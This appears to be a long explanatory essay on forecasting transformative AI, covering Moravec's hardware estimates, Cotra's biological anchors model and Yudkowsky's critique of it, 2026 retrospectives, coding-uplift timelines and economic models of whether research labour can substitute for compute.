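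The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec said it would. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1980s estimate for a whole brain. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. By that estimate computers were now fast enough, but the program for human-level AI was still missing, much as McCarthy would have predicted. However, Moravec's estimate covered only the computing power needed to run such a program, not to train one, and nobody in 2004 was using a supercomputer to train a general-purpose network.

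Other forecasters of the period used the same method. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and also discussed how people might create the software. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Byrnes had in mind a graphics chip from that period that cost about $1,600 and performed 83 trillion floating-point operations a second, so Kurzweil's price forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about 400.

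### Cotra's anchors

The most elaborate forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* by Ajeya Cotra (2020), a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated the compute needed to run a machine and the compute needed to train it, which Turing and Moravec had left out. She forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, which she expected to raise world economic growth from about 3 to about 30 per cent a year.

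An anchor is a biological quantity used as a starting point for the estimate. She used six, and gave each a probability of being roughly the right guide to the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it rests on | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^24, which she raised to about 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network on the scale of a brain that learns from very short tasks | from about 10^31 | 20% |
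| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | between the short and medium horizons | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, learning from tasks of hours or days | between the short and long horizons | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, learning from tasks of months or years | up to about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | what all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
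| None of these | more than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

For the neural networks she multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does for each second of its experience, which she put at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. The part in brackets is the number of examples the model must learn from. It grows a little more slowly than P because she took α to be about 0.8. K is a constant fitted to existing networks.

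H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience that goes into one example. A model learning to answer customers' calls can learn something from nearly every word, while one learning how to master a new subject may need months of experience to find out whether its approach worked. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the choice between a horizon of a second and one of a year accounts for about the whole gap between 10^31 and 10^38, which is much larger than the effect of disputes about the speed of the brain.

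For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over 600 million years was about as capable as a nematode, at 10^4 FLOP a second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP a second for about 10^16 seconds, or 10^41 FLOP in total. The seven billion people alive when she wrote computed at about the same rate as the nematodes.

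Her lifetime anchor is close to Turing's assumption that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child. She thought this anchor was unlikely to be right, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train and cost around a million dollars. She also reasoned that if a few thousand times as much compute were enough for a transformative machine, some company would probably have built one, or at least made a great deal of money from earlier attempts. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10^27.

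This argument assumes that companies already know what program to train. If the obstacle is a missing idea, they could have had enough compute for years without noticing. Cotra avoided this difficulty by defining her requirement as the compute needed with 2020 methods. She accounted for future ideas with a separate rate of algorithmic progress, which is the only part of her model that reflects the founders' belief.

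At the price of the computation used to train AlphaStar, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^31 FLOP would have cost about $100 trillion, more than the world produced in 2020. Most of Cotra's anchors, her estimates of the computation required, were therefore decades away unless computing became much cheaper. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Her best evidence was OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train image-recognition networks had halved every sixteen months. She thought this rate too fast for a machine that did not exist, because researchers could not directly measure their progress towards it. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

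According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The last figure is well below 100 per cent partly because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

### What an unknown method needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the late 1990s, replied with an imaginary conversation that begins with Moravec in 1988 and ends with Open Philanthropy in 2020. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of computing power but nothing comparable for the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

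Yudkowsky argued that we cannot infer from biology how much computing power human-level AI needs. The brain shows how much calculation one intelligent design uses, and evolution shows how much a blind search used to find it, but neither sets a minimum or a maximum for an engineer who uses another method. He compared this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Such a forecast looks absurd because we know roughly how brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how each would use calculation to think, and he saw no reason to expect a closer match there.

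Yudkowsky also thought these forecasts would mostly overestimate the computation needed, because the most efficient known way of building a mind should need less and less of it as knowledge accumulates. Someone who in 2006 used evolution's total computation as a middle estimate should have expected it to prove too high, even without being able to name the better method. Yudkowsky expected the same of estimates based on training brain-sized networks.

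He found Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress inadequate because it assumes that researchers keep using the same approach with slightly less compute. If algorithms double in efficiency every two or three years, as she assumed, a programmer with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to write a program that played Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute that AlphaGo used. He found this hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues' work on the Transformer supports his doubt, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale and so can't be described by a single efficiency factor.

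Yudkowsky and McCarthy agree that the compute a builder needs depends on what the builder knows. McCarthy concluded that the computers of the 1970s were enough. Yudkowsky claimed only that a sufficiently expert builder could use less compute than a brain does, and that nobody knows how much a builder with today's knowledge would need. Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend but almost useless for forecasting.

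Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard, but defended the anchors as a way to set bounds in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge supports this use. If a clumsy method would work with a certain amount of compute, and better knowledge can only reduce the amount needed, then the year when people can afford that much compute is a latest date. The bound holds only if the clumsy method would work and compute keeps getting cheaper. Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that evolution's total compute or less would be enough.

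Yudkowsky also noted an old joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median was about thirty years away, which is a good reason to be suspicious of her forecast but does not refute it. Moravec's forecasts do not fit the pattern, since they put the necessary hardware ten years ahead, then twenty, then about forty, then about thirty.

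### The forecast after six years

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares the assumptions of Cotra's model with measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, relies on a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025 on Tom Davidson's revision of the model. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

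Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Crox put the actual growth at 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, so they roughly anticipated the boom in data centres. They ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms. They expected these to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but Epoch's figures show them improving threefold a year.

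Alexander describes the distance between the models of 2020 and the requirement as about twelve powers of ten. The two growth rates cover it in very different times:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

With a 2020 start, that gives about 2042 and 2032. Crox's own recalculation with Epoch's rates moves Davidson's median from 2043 to 2030. Alexander blames the OpenAI figure that Cotra relied on, which measured progress on a task that had become easy. Researchers find large improvements more easily on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve.

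This comparison tests the growth rates but not the amount of compute a transformative machine would need. Nobody has built one, so nobody knows whether it takes 10^27 FLOP or 10^35. The 10.7-fold growth rate is also uncertain, because it multiplies gains from algorithms and hardware as if they were independent. The kind of compute that matters has changed too. Since 2024 developers have improved models by letting them calculate for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model of training runs did not include. Alexander thinks this made little difference on the scale of her forecast. He also notes that Yudkowsky had expected a new method to make Cotra's model obsolete, and that by early 2026 none had.

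The blogger nostalgebraist had objected that the model amounted to the assumption that compute would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford any method, however wasteful. Alexander thought this was unfair to the model's structure but right in spirit, since one or two parameters determined the answer. Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for several parameters, so her forecast gave too little probability to early dates.

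Cotra shortened her forecast before most of this evidence was available. Her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030. She no longer required a machine that could do nearly all scientific work, because one that could do most of AI research might soon produce it. The AI research machine might also need to learn only from short tasks, which would lower H. One reader raised the question that later proved to matter most, whether algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years.

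She has continued to underestimate AI progress. She now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made for the year in January 2026 already seemed much too conservative. Months later, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that she had also been wrong to doubt that an AI could get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she checked for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found that this was less clear than she had assumed.

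### Forecasts from task length and coding speed

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, no longer uses the brain to set the computing requirement. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median arrival date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

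Their model is still based on effective compute, but they use what existing models can do to estimate how much an automated coder needs. They began with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. This is a different quantity from Cotra's H. They found it hard to say what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

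The group gives most weight to uplift and offers a simple version of the calculation. Uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20:

log₂ (19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that is about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4, though people may well overrate a tool they use and sell. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time gives the spring of 2030. Starting from 4 with the 3.5-month doubling time the group derived from the surveys gives the spring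 of 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizon gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three by judgement, and the group admits it may have favoured values that confirmed its existing views. Another member, Brendan, thought the model too confident and cut its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. All their forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

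Forecasters who use these methods no longer need to know how the brain works, but they assume that present trends will continue beyond what anyone has observed. They have also become less sure about training compute, the main quantity in the older forecasts. The group writes that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Whether research effort can replace compute

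An automated coder would supply plenty of the programming labour that Turing thought was scarce. How much this would speed up AI depends on whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of compute. Cotra reasoned in 2022 that if a piece of research would take the field ten years, AI systems that made researchers ten times as productive would cut that to one. A reader replied that this assumes human labour is the main limit on AI research. The reader argued that much recent progress had come from simple, mostly unoriginal techniques using massive compute, and that removing the humans would not get more out of the computers.

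Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. A company will use more compute for each researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. If σ is above 1, the company can replace one with the other fairly easily, and economists call the two substitutes. If it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and they are complements. A common model of research output Y from compute K and labour L is:

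Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and L then increases a thousandfold while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2.6 | about 330 | unlimited |

The equal weights are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on them. When the elasticity σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute can speed up research only to a limit. A fourfold speedup in labour, the figure from Anthropic's survey, would make research only 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.5, and twice as fast if σ is 1. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate the AI Futures Project used, put the uplift for AI research labour as a whole at 1.7.

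In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using a decade of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Their basic model put σ at about 2.6, while a second model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments put it close to zero. These estimates fall at opposite ends of the table, the first implying a gain of several hundredfold and the second no gain.

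Research compute grew enormously in that decade, but so did the compute needed to train the best model. Measured in raw FLOP, each researcher used far more compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that the companies could easily substitute compute for researchers. But the number of frontier-sized experiments the companies could run increased little. So σ depends on how often researchers have to experiment at full scale. Barnett's estimate that many innovations needed only a few chips to develop favours a higher σ. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale favours a lower σ, because a researcher with a small machine might have tried it and seen little reason to continue. With ten years of data from four companies, Whitfill and Wu could not decide between the two.

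Better judgement about which experiments to run, which researchers call taste, could also save compute. Lifland raised his estimate of the best human's advantage in taste over the median one from 3.7-fold to fourfold. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in taste on tasks whose answers the testers could check. These tasks are presumably easier than open research problems, where nobody knows in advance which experiment is worth running. If the result holds more widely, AI systems could reduce the number of experiments as well as write the code for them. A fourfold saving is equivalent to two doublings of compute, which is useful, but compute would still be important.

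If AI systems do the research, a feedback loop becomes possible. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far produces *r* doublings in efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about four-fifths as long, and progress accelerates until some other limit stops it. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about a third longer, and progress slows unless the company buys more chips. This calculation assumes research needs only researchers. If σ is well below 1, the company soon runs short of compute for experiments and the loop weakens, whatever the initial value of *r*.

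A better training algorithm is of no use until somebody trains a model with it, which takes time as well as compute. The AI Futures Project left this time out of its forecasting model until August 2026. Adding it lowered the model's estimate of the chance of very fast progress after an automated coder arrives. Brendan also allowed for delays that a mathematical model might miss. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and an AI that matches the best human experts at nearly every mental task.
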